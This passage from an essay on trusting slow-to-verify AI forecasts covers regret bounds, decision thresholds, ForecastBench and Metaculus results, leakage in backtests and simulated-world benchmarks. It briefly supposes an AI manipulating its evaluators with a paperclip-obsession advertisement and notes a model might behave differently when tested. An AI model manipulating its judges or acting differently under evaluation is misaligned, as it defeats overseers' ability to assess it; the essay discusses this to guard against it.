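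Christiano also gives a more formal definition. Let ρ be the most any one decision can change the total value of the outcome, and let *k* be the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results. The damage it can do in that time is at most ρ*k*. Over *T* decisions, the aim is for the system to fall short of a well-aligned one by at most a constant multiple of ρ*k*√*T*. Since √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the average shortfall per decision shrinks over time. Proofs of this kind of bound exist only for a simpler class of learning problems, but he argues that neural networks should behave similarly.

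A slow check increases *k*, so it can turn a low-stakes use into a high-stakes one even if no single decision becomes more important. Suppose a clinic uses the blood protein to screen 1,000 people a year. If frozen samples can show within six months whether the protein predicts the disease, the clinic will have screened 500 people before it learns of a mistake, compared with 10,000 if it has to wait ten years.

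Christiano acknowledges that the best decision may depend on facts that people get no feedback on for years. In those cases he settles for a system that does as well as an aligned one in expectation, which means relying on someone's judgement of the odds instead of on results. He also warns that even when every decision is low-stakes, the world can deteriorate badly through thousands of small steps that people do not understand.

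### Judging in foresight and in hindsight

An action can change the people who judge it, so it is not always best to wait and let them judge it by its results. Suppose an AI system can show an advertisement that makes people obsessed with paperclips and delighted to be so. Afterwards they will say that showing it was an excellent decision, even though they would probably have rejected that future if they had considered a description of it beforehand.

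In the SmartVault, people judge the predicted footage before the system acts, which is an evaluation in *foresight*. An evaluation in *hindsight* comes after the action and its effects. Developers can combine the two by training the predictor on what happened after earlier actions, while people decide in advance which predicted outcomes they want. This protects people's judgement from the effects of the action, but it doesn't prevent forecasting errors or tampering with the cameras.

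Foresight gets harder as the future becomes stranger. People who can't tell whether an unfamiliar society is going well may be tempted to ask whether its members look happy, which means relying on hindsight again. One possible remedy is for people today to judge only whether next year looks good and, if it does, to trust the people of next year to judge the year after. Each judgment is easier, but a slow decline might go unnoticed at every step.

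For the policing forecast, the city council can decide before the patrols begin what would count as success, such as a fall in the robberies residents report in a survey. Police records would be a worse measure because the patrols may affect them. The council should still check afterward whether robberies fell.

Someone judging another person's decision should ask what that person could have known at the time. An official who requires 80% confidence before acting, and acts on claims that are 90% likely to be true, will still act on a false claim one time in ten. One bad result is therefore weak evidence that the official was wrong to act.

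### What different uses need

The following arrangement is this text's own, not an established scale, and the ratios are only illustrative.

| Use of the claim | Example of *L*/*B* | Probability needed | Errors to guard against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis to test | 0.1 | About 9% | Too many false leads for the testing budget |
| Reversible advice | 1 to 4 | 50–80% | Frequent errors on claims of the same kind |
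| Wide or irreversible action | 20 or more | Over 95% | Frequent errors, and also systematic or chosen ones |

Drug regulation has a comparable scale. Krebs and colleagues explain that regulators in Canada and the United States normally require "substantial evidence" that a drug works, which people have interpreted as two well-controlled trials. Canada also accepts "promising evidence" for drugs that address an unmet need or have a better balance of benefits and risks than existing ones. Promising evidence can include non-randomised studies, or early measurements that nobody has validated as predictors of the outcome that matters.

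The Canadian categories grade the evidence, while the table starts from how the knowledge will be used, but both require less evidence when the expected benefit is large compared with the risk. Requiring less evidence has drawbacks. Krebs and colleagues cite research showing that most drugs approved through the faster Canadian and American routes later received low ratings for therapeutic value, and that drugs approved this way were more likely to have serious safety problems. A model might behave differently when it is being tested, but a drug cannot, so the Canadian categories do not cover deliberate errors.

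### When the gain, the loss and the probability are unknown

One objection is that nobody knows *B*, *L* or *p*. This has been a problem for the threshold model in medicine. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that nobody can know in advance how much a treatment will help or harm a particular patient, so the figures have to come from groups of patients. They also report that doctors have not used the model widely, because its thresholds seemed implausibly different from the ones doctors apply in practice.

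Rough estimates of *L* and *B* are often enough. If *L* is between two and eight times *B*, the threshold is between 0.67 and 0.89. Anywhere in that range, a claim that is 95% likely to be true passes and one that is 50% likely fails. More precise estimates would matter only for claims with a probability between 0.67 and 0.89.

Only the average value of *p* matters in a single decision, so uncertainty about *p* needs no special treatment. If *p* is equally likely to be 0.60 or 0.95, the average is 0.775, just below a threshold of 0.80. People should also use the average loss, not the typical one. If a mistake usually causes a loss of 200 but has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 40,000, the average loss is 598. With a gain of 100, using the average raises the threshold from 0.67 to 0.86.

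Some disagreements about *B* and *L* are about values, so no check will resolve them. Djulbegovic and colleagues include a term for how much a patient minds the harm of treatment compared with the harm of the disease. For drugs that prevent blood clots but can cause bleeding, a patient who minds the bleeding twice as much should have twice as high a threshold for accepting treatment. In the policing case, residents who fear robbery and residents who fear being stopped by the police may reasonably set different thresholds for the same forecast.

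The most serious difficulty is a biased *p*. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.9 and the true figure is 0.6, acting appears to be worth 50 in the running example but is worth −100. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose telling models to answer only if they are more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. With *t* at 0.8, a mistake loses four times as many points as a correct answer gains, the same ratio as in the example. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that such a rule gives a model an incentive but does not ensure that its estimate of its probability of being right is accurate.

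In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models such penalties on very hard expert questions. The models still answered almost everything, even when a mistake lost them ten points or more. GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence averaged 91%, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 percentage points. The researchers then applied the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence to decide which questions to answer. All ten models compared lost fewer points, but they still scored below zero, which is the score for never answering.

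Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found similar behaviour in small open models. Telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" increased the share of abstentions from 20% to 91%, but with that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point. Moon also corrected the models' self-assessments using one set of trivia questions and then applied thresholds to another set. At a threshold of 0.75, this method did worse than the simple instruction. If a correction transfers poorly between two sets of trivia questions, we have little reason to expect one learned on quickly checked questions to hold for five-year forecasts. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. For now, the person using a claim should set the threshold and get *p* from something other than the model's self-assessment.

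When the stakes are very high, the rule can require more checking than anyone could realistically do. If *L* is 10,000 times *B*, the claim must be about 99.99% likely to be true. By the rule of three, a track record would need about 30,000 independent claims of the same kind, with no errors, to support that figure. Nobody will have such a record for claims that are slow to check, so it is usually more practical to reduce *L*, for instance by limiting how many people the action can affect.

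## Scoring forecasts that resolve late

A *track record* is the scored results of a source's earlier claims. It lets people judge a model's forecasts without relying on the model's self-assessment. When forecasts take years to resolve, people have to plan the record at the start, because they can rarely fix a vague question or fill in a missing probability once they know the outcome.

### Keeping a record

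The scorer first writes a question with a deadline and names the source that will settle it, such as a government's published crime figures. The forecaster then gives a probability, and the scorer stores it with the date so that nobody can change it. When the question resolves, the scorer calculates the Brier score and compares it with the scores of others who answered the same question at about the same time. If nobody else answered, the scorer can compare it with the score of a simple rule, such as always forecasting the base rate.

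Few people did all of this in the past. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser looked for old forecasts covering ten years or more, for Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, to find out how far a grantmaking organisation should rely on such forecasts. One forecast from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't define "reliable". Another, from 1967, gave a precise figure for the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. Researchers still had to guess whether it was right, because the two sources they found disagreed and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

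Most of the forecasters gave no probabilities, and there was usually no simple rule to compare their forecasts with. Muehlhauser found no sign that the organisers of even the best-known exercises had ever checked the results. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, the benchmark by Karger and colleagues, applies these steps to AI systems on a large scale. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) describes its two types of question. A program generates *dataset questions* from regularly updated data, such as share prices or counts of conflict events. *Market questions* come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and more often require judgement about one-off events. Epoch AI points out that the outcomes cannot have been in the training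 data, because nobody knows them when the models answer.

The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and newer AI systems have answered different ones, so their raw Brier scores are not comparable. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) uses the benchmark's published code and data to work out how the benchmark adjusts for this. The main leaderboard measures the difficulty of a market question by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due, and subtracts this from the forecaster's squared error. For example, if an event happens after the market gave it 70% and a forecaster gave it 80%, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market.

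By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. Their Brier score on these was 0.0830, compared with 0.1003 for the market, so their adjusted score was −0.0173.

The adjustment is fair only if a forecaster's advantage over the market doesn't depend on how hard the question is. Dominus found that it does, since the average forecaster does best relative to the market on questions where the market is least certain. But correcting for this changed the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006.

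New systems appear on the main leaderboard after 50 days. Dominus reports that the rankings on market questions have largely stabilised by then, although only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter stay there. A preliminary leaderboard, which uses only dataset questions, shows results after about ten days. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (April 2026) describes how unstable it can be. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters on it, but only one was still ahead by mid-April, after more questions had resolved.

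### "Statistically indistinguishable"

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the main leaderboard. The best was from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system, which combines several models and searches for current information, was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

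The institute reports a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16.

A high p-value does not show that two forecasters are equal, because the test may be too small to detect a difference between them. To show that they are equal for practical purposes, a tester has to decide in advance what gap would be too small to matter, then show that the true gap is very probably smaller than that.

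Suppose a gap of 0.017 would matter and score differences have the standard deviation of 0.15 assumed earlier. Even if two forecasters are equal, a tester would need about 670 independent questions for an 80% chance of ruling out a gap that large in either direction. With 57 questions, the tester could expect to rule out only gaps larger than about 0.058. The superforecasters also have 521 resolved dataset questions, but some concern the same data series on different dates, so the questions are not all independent.

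The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, and that the results may change as more questions resolve. The confidence intervals also overlap substantially, so the institute considers the results more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than with AI beating them.

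### Old human scores and copied prices

Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. *Not So Fast*, its reply to the institute's announcement, mainly objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human scores date from 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and did little updating, although randomised trials have shown that teams do better. Matching their scores therefore doesn't mean matching the best that people can do.

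The institute plans a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. That would remove the two-year gap, but Good Judgment says the other flaws will remain if the design stays the same.

A second objection is that, although ForecastBench includes questions from a week to ten years ahead, the ones resolved so far are mostly short-range, as Good Judgment points out. This also makes the comparison with superforecasters uneven, because their 2024 questions have had two years to resolve, while a new system's may have had only 50 days. If AI systems are relatively weaker at long range, their early scores will look too good, and subtracting each question's difficulty will not fix that.

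The third objection is that some systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent price for each market question. The institute itself had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices, and that 26 of the 122 matched them exactly.

Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by simply copying the market price. On the site's index, perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. In August 2026, copying the price would have scored 70.9, and three-quarters of the leaderboard's entries scored that or lower. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, so simple copying cannot explain Cassi's result. The superforecasters had seen the prices too. Dominus tested 527 entries against the market and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of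 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

ForecastBench also runs its own, simpler models with and without the prices. They scored 68.1 with prices and 51.5 without, which is hardly better than always answering 50%. The foreign ministry may find no market price for a war between two particular states, so it needs to know how well a system forecasts without one. The main leaderboard doesn't show this for Cassi's system, because it has no matching set of forecasts made without prices.

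### The Metaculus contests

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest open to people and AI systems. The Hindustan Times reported that an AI won it for the first time on September 5, 2026. Other AIs came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), published while the cup was still running, and judged that AI systems were now close. He has been working with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that came third in the spring 2026 cup.

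Luck strongly affects who wins. Each season has about 50 questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026). In the Metaculus simulation described earlier, a forecaster with noticeable errors beat a perfect one in about a quarter of contests of that size. Three AIs finishing in the top five is better evidence than one finishing first, but the three may have shared sources and so been lucky together. The entrants are also not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the cup covers only about four months.

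Metaculus runs a separate series of contests between ten professional forecasters and the best bots, which cannot copy the professionals' forecasts because they cannot see them. The professionals' lead fell from 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 for the summer (p = 0.935). Good Judgment had cited the professionals' "large margin" in this series as evidence against parity, but the margin was not large in either 2026 season.

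Metaculus warned against reading its spring result as a tie, because there was too little data to establish one. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

### Questions that resolve early

Many long-range questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date. They can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline, so anyone who scores the resolved questions before then is using a sample biased toward "yes".

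Suppose there are 100 questions about different events, each with a true 20% chance of happening within ten years. One forecaster gives 90% to every event, and another correctly gives 20%. For the first ten years, every question that resolves will resolve "yes". The first forecaster scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 on each of them, and the second scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. At the deadline, about 80 questions resolve "no" at once. The final averages are

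- 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.65 for the forecaster who said 90%
- 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16 for the forecaster who said 20%

The ranking is therefore wrong for ten years and reverses on the last day. Asking more questions would not help, because they would all have the same bias. Subtracting the market's score would not help either. If the market had also said 20%, the forecaster who said 90% would appear to beat it by 0.63.

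The bias goes the other way for questions about whether something will last. If the question is whether a treaty will still be in force in ten years, only the treaty's collapse can settle the question early, so pessimists score better at first.

One solution is to leave a group of questions unscored until all of them have reached their deadlines. A faster one is to add questions with earlier deadlines. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the formula that connects short and long periods. If an event has the same probability *f* in each period, independently of the others, its probability over *T* periods is

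*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ

By this formula, a 20% chance over ten years implies a 4.4% chance over the first two, while a 90% chance implies 37%. After two years, about 4 of the 100 events will have happened, which fits 4.4% and is far below 37%.

| Forecast for ten years | Score on early "yes" answers only | Expected score on two-year questions | Expected final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
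| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The two-year questions give the right ranking because both the "yes" and the "no" answers count. Asking for the two-year forecasts directly is better, since a forecaster may believe most of the risk comes later. In that case, the two-year results test only the first part of the ten-year forecast.

### Human forecasts over 25 years

Muehlhauser had hoped for better evidence from forecasts that Philip Tetlock collected from experts in 1988 and 1997, most of which would resolve by 2022. Tetlock and colleagues have since scored some of them. In both years, the forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether countries' borders would change or a region would secede.

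The researchers chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance. Among the 25-year questions, the event happened in 5 of 42 cases for nuclear weapons (12%) and 9 of 40 for borders (23%).

Their follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), measures accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher chance to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect discrimination scores 1.

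| Topic | Forecasters | AUC at 5 years | AUC at 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons | Others | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders and secession | Specialists and others | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Everyone did much better than guessing, even at 25 years. Specialists did better than the others on nuclear weapons, with Brier scores averaging 0.034 and 0.057 respectively across all horizons. They had no advantage on borders, where the scores were 0.097 and 0.092. Brier scores also worsened 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons as the horizon lengthened.

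Tetlock and colleagues accept the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that specialists know what technology and political motives a country needs to build nuclear weapons. Borders change for many different local reasons, so general expertise helps less.

The evidence is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and most completed their nuclear forecasts in about an hour. The nuclear results also depend on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and only one of the 42 five-year forecasts came true (the 1997 question about Pakistan). The AUC of 0.98 therefore measures how well specialists picked out a single event. Specialists also gave Iran, on average, a 52% chance of becoming a nuclear power within 25 years, and it didn't become one. Tetlock and colleagues say that a nuclear Iran would not by itself have erased the specialists' advantage,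 but that the advantage would have vanished quickly if other countries in the region had followed.

Nobody has comparable results for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) calls the 25-year study the "lone bright spot" in long-range research, but notes that it covers only people. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement is still better over periods of years. He added that good AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this rigorously.

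### What a short-range record supports

A system that forecasts as well as superforecasters on hundreds of resolved questions can be trusted to some degree on similar questions. If the ministry wants to know whether a ceasefire will last until next month, it can reasonably use the system's probability in its decision, provided the system has the same kind of information it had in the test.

A forecaster's record in one subject may not carry over to another, even for short-range forecasts. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, although their methods work well in most other fields. Its explanations include one large run of bad luck, since advances in AI are correlated, and the forecasters' habit of starting from historical base rates when AI is changing unusually fast.

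A good short-range record supports much less confidence in the forecast of war within five years. In the 25-year study, accuracy fell slowly on one topic and quickly on the other. Specialists had a short-range advantage only on the topic where accuracy fell slowly. This may be a useful sign, but two topics are not enough to establish a rule.

A good short-range score can also hide an error that grows with time. Suppose one model gives a 0.3% chance of war each month and another gives 1%. If the true chance is 0.3%, the second model's expected Brier score is only 0.00005 worse, too small a difference for an ordinary forecasting contest to detect. But over five years, a constant 0.3% a month means a 16% chance of war, while 1% a month means 45%. The ministry would need the outcomes of about 1,200 independent one-month forecasts to tell the two rates apart.

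## Finding evidence about a forecaster before outcomes arrive

While they wait for outcomes, testers can compare a forecaster's predictions with one another or with other people's, and score it on past or simulated events. These checks can expose a forecaster that nobody should rely on for something like the five-year forecast of war, but they don't settle whether that forecast is right.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

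Probabilities must obey certain rules whatever happens in the world. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten of these rules into tests. If F is the forecaster's probability, and P and Q are events, the rules include:

- Negation: F(P) + F(not P) = 1.
- Conjunction: F(P and Q) cannot be higher than F(P) or F(Q), or lower than F(P) + F(Q) − 1.
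- Conditional: F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q).

If a forecaster's probabilities break a rule, at least one of them must be wrong. Suppose the model gives a 15% chance of war within five years, a 30% chance that a border treaty collapses, a 20% chance of war if it collapses, and a 10% chance of both collapse and war. These forecasts pass the conjunction check, because 10% is below both 15% and 30%, but fail the conditional check, because 30% × 20% is 6%, not 10%.

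Anyone who could bet at the model's odds would be certain to profit from this contradiction. They would sell, for $10, a bet that pays $100 if the treaty collapses and there is war. They would also buy two bets. One costs $6 and pays $20 if the treaty collapses. The other costs $20, pays $100 if the treaty collapses and there is war, and is refunded if the treaty holds.

| Bet | Treaty holds | Collapse, no war | Collapse and war |
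|---|---|---|---|
| Sell "collapse and war" | +$10 | +$10 | −$90 |
| Buy "war if collapse" | $0 | −$20 | +$80 |
| Buy "collapse" | −$6 | +$14 | +$14 |
| Total | +$4 | +$4 | +$4 |

Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee against an automated market using the model's probabilities as prices. For the negation check, if the model gives *p* to an event and *q* to its opposite, the measure is

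−2 ln[√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)]

If two forecasts should add up to 100%, forecasts of 50% and 60% score 0.010, which is the threshold for failing. Forecasts of 1% and 89% are also ten points off, but they score 0.057 because the measure gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100%.

The researchers ran the checks on eight language models, using questions that had already resolved, so they could compare each model's inconsistency with its Brier score. A correlation near 1 in the following table means the more inconsistent forecasters were also less accurate.

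| Check | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions generated from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Disjunction (P or Q) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Better models tend to do better at everything, which explains part of these correlations. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, so the ten checks combined were only slightly more informative than the exam. The conditional check did clearly better on both sets of questions, but it was the best of ten checks on a small group of forecasters, so its true correlation is probably lower.

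Making a forecaster more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues wrote a program that asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusted its answers until they agreed. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in Brier score. A forecaster can pass the negation check by answering 50% to everything. Developers who train a model to pass consistency checks may therefore destroy the checks' value as evidence.

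Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) did the reverse in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, training a model for accuracy and then measuring its consistency. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles. The resulting model, OpenForecaster, roughly matched much larger models on 302 new questions. The researchers then ran the ten checks on it, using questions that resolve by 2028.

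| Check | Inconsistency before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.039 | 0.033 |
| Conjunction | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 |
| All ten combined | 0.031 | 0.026 |

The combined figure fell by about 15%, and a second, statistical measure of inconsistency fell by 4%. Chandak and colleagues give improvements of 44% and 19% in their main text, but their detailed results do not support those numbers. The score for negation became 46% worse. Someone who saw only the consistency scores would hardly have noticed that the model had become a much better short-range forecaster. Nobody knows yet whether its forecasts for 2028 improved too.

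The ministry can still use these checks on the war forecast itself by asking the model for the probability of peace, of war by other dates and of war under various conditions. If the answers conflict, the ministry should not rely on the 15%. If they agree, it has learned less, because a model that gives 40% to war and 60% to peace is just as consistent as one that gives 15% and 85%.

### Rewarding agreement with other forecasters

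In *reciprocal scoring*, organisers recruit two groups of skilled forecasters, keep them apart, and pay each group according to how closely its forecasts match the other's. If the members of one group expect the other to come close to the truth, their best strategy is to estimate the truth as well as they can.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews two studies of this method that Ezra Karger and his colleagues published in 2021. In one, the organisers randomly assigned people to earn more either for accurate forecasts or for correctly predicting the forecasts of a group of superforecasters. The second group's forecasts were slightly less accurate, but the difference was not significant. The two groups spent similar amounts of time on the questions and consulted similar numbers of sources. In the other study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted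 each other's estimates of how various policies would affect deaths from COVID-19.

The method fails when both groups make the same mistake. Suppose the true probability of war is 2%, but everyone has read the same alarming report and says 15%. The two groups' answers match, so they collect the full reward. A forecaster who finds the flaw in the report and correctly answers 2% loses money because that answer is 13 points away from the other group's.

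AI models may be especially prone to shared errors, since most of them learned from much the same text. Using people as the second group does not solve the problem. A model that learns to predict what people will say is becoming the human simulator described earlier, and reciprocal scoring would give a perfect human simulator the highest possible score.

### Tests on past events

In a *backtest*, the tester picks a past date, limits the model to information from before that date, and asks about events that have happened since. The ministry could ask a model to forecast, as of 2020, which states would be at war by 2025, and score the answers the same day. The score means little if information about the outcome reached the model before it answered, a problem called *leakage*. Paleka and colleagues, in their paper on the pitfalls of evaluating AI forecasters, found leakage through training data,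 search engines and the choice of questions.

Developers usually publish a cutoff date for a model's training data as guidance for users, but they do not guarantee it. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 gave its cutoff as October 2023 and answered that it had no record of President Biden meeting President Xi in 2023. When researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of the meeting, November 15. This is not conclusive evidence that its training data ran past October, because newspapers had discussed a November meeting that month and the model may have guessed the date.

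A model's release date is a safer limit, since training has finished by then. But using it makes clean backtests very short. If a model came out in June 2026, a tester in October 2026 has four months of events to use. A clean five-year backtest needs a five-year-old model, which would be far weaker than the one the ministry wants to consult.

Search engines cause leakage because their date filters are unreliable. Researchers searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation, and limited the results to pages from January to September 2024. One result mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which it won that October. Even when a page's date is right, its rank can reflect later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before the COVID-19 pandemic prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only later.

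Removing every page that reveals the outcome creates another bias. An earlier version of such a page may have contained a wrong prediction that would have misled the forecaster, and the filter removes that too. Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of news sites instead of search engines, and gave the model only articles published at least a month before each question resolved.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a tester reuses the question in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the only answer anyone could know by 2025 is "no". A model that knows the date of the test can infer this answer without forecasting anything. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another. Testers can avoid this flaw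 by using a question only if they could have confirmed any of its possible answers by the date of the test.

Questions that testers write afterwards from news reports have a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such dataset asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a specific block of a street in Detroit. A question that specific suggests that someone did. On the yes-or-no questions in that dataset, even simple classifiers were right more than 80% of the time. Chandak and colleagues had a similar problem with their training questions, more than 40% of which initially contained the answer. When they trained a model without removing these leaks, its forecasts got worse.

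Paleka and colleagues acknowledge they have no proof that leakage inflated the published results of AI forecasters. But leakage usually helps a forecaster, so a bad backtest score is more convincing than a good one.

### Models trained only on old text

Backtests stay clean for only a short time, so some researchers have tried training new models on old documents. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. In principle, a tester could ask it about the next five, 25 or 90 years and score every answer immediately.

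So far, Talkie's developers have measured how surprising later events are to the model. They calculated the probability that Talkie assigns to each of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. For a text with probability *p*, the surprise is −log₂ *p* divided by the text's length in bytes. For a 100-byte description, an increase of 0.1 in this measure means that the model assigns the text a probability about 1,000 times lower. Average surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

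This measure is still far from a forecasting score because it combines two effects. A description of a moon landing may score as surprising because the model did not predict the event or because the description uses words that nobody wrote in 1930. The levelling off could therefore mean that the 1990s were no harder to foresee than the 1960s, or only that the vocabulary was already about as unfamiliar as it could get.

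Talkie also has leakage, because some of its training documents carry the wrong date and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. The developers built a filter to detect anachronisms, but an earlier version still had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The current version also contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A good forecast about the 1940s would therefore be little evidence of forecasting skill. Later training added another modern influence, because the developers used Claude models to rate Talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it.

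Even a perfectly clean model of this kind would not be the model the ministry uses. Levine and colleagues trained a second model of the same design on modern web text with the same amount of computation, and Talkie did worse than it on standard tests. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 closed only about half the gap. Poor scans are part of the reason. For the same computation, a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old pages gets only 30% of the benefit it would get from human transcriptions. History after 1930 also happened only once, and the Second World War affected so much of it that thousands of questions might provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

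### Simulated worlds

A simulation can supply many histories on which to test a forecaster. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. Computer players play the first 60 turns, then the researchers freeze the game and give the forecaster a report with maps and about 300 lines of text and tables. The forecaster answers questions about seven points between turn 90 and turn 270, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The later turns stay hidden until the forecaster has answered.

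No training data contains the outcomes of these games, and people have published no opinions about them for a model to copy. Questions about the frozen turn test whether the model has understood the report. Nine selected models answered almost all of these questions correctly, so their mistakes about later turns were mostly forecasting errors.

Those errors were large. Across all seven points, the nine models' Brier scores ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while always answering 50% would score 0.25. The models' average score was 0.205 at turn 90 and 0.287 at turn 210. In a pilot with ten people and 24 questions about quantities, the human average was no better than spreading the probability evenly over all the options, so there is no useful human standard yet.

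The simulation is useful to the ministry only if skill at forecasting Freeciv correlates with skill at forecasting real events. For 30 models tested on both, the rank correlation between their Freeciv scores and their scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions was 0.43. It was 0.63 for Freeciv forecasts 30 turns ahead but only 0.17 for those 150 turns ahead. The real questions that have resolved so far are mostly short-range, so the weaker correlation at long range doesn't show which test is flawed.

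The benchmark has 4,655 yes-or-no questions but only 11 game worlds, or about 423 per world. If the score differences within a world have a correlation of 0.05, the whole set gives about as much information as 210 independent questions. More worlds would help, and they are easy to produce. Lee and colleagues also suggest replaying each frozen game many times with different random numbers. A tester could then compare a forecast of 15% with how often the event happened in, say, 1,000 replays, instead of with a single outcome.

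### When more capable models forecast worse

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) used the same games to test whether more capable models make better forecasts. It compared 28 models' forecasts with their scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability. On yes-or-no questions, the more capable models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.45.

The researchers also asked each model for a range, given as five values for a quantity such as a civilisation's treasury, including one that the model estimated the result had a 90% chance of falling below. They scored these ranges with a measure that amounts to adding up Brier scores over every possible threshold. More capable models scored better at 30 turns ahead (a correlation of +0.67) but worse at 210 turns (−0.42, 95% interval −0.72 to −0.02).

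The main cause was the upper end of the ranges. When something grows fast, more capable models recognise the pattern and extend it further, so they make very large errors if the growth stops. Suppose an epidemic has reached 1,000 cases a week. Two models each give a 50% chance of more than 1,000 weekly cases in 20 weeks, but one sets its 90% value at 5,000 cases and the other at 5 million. If cases fall to 200, both models get the same Brier score on whether cases would exceed 1,000. But the penalty for a 90% value that is too high is a tenth of the excess, which is 480 for the first model and about 500,000 for the second.

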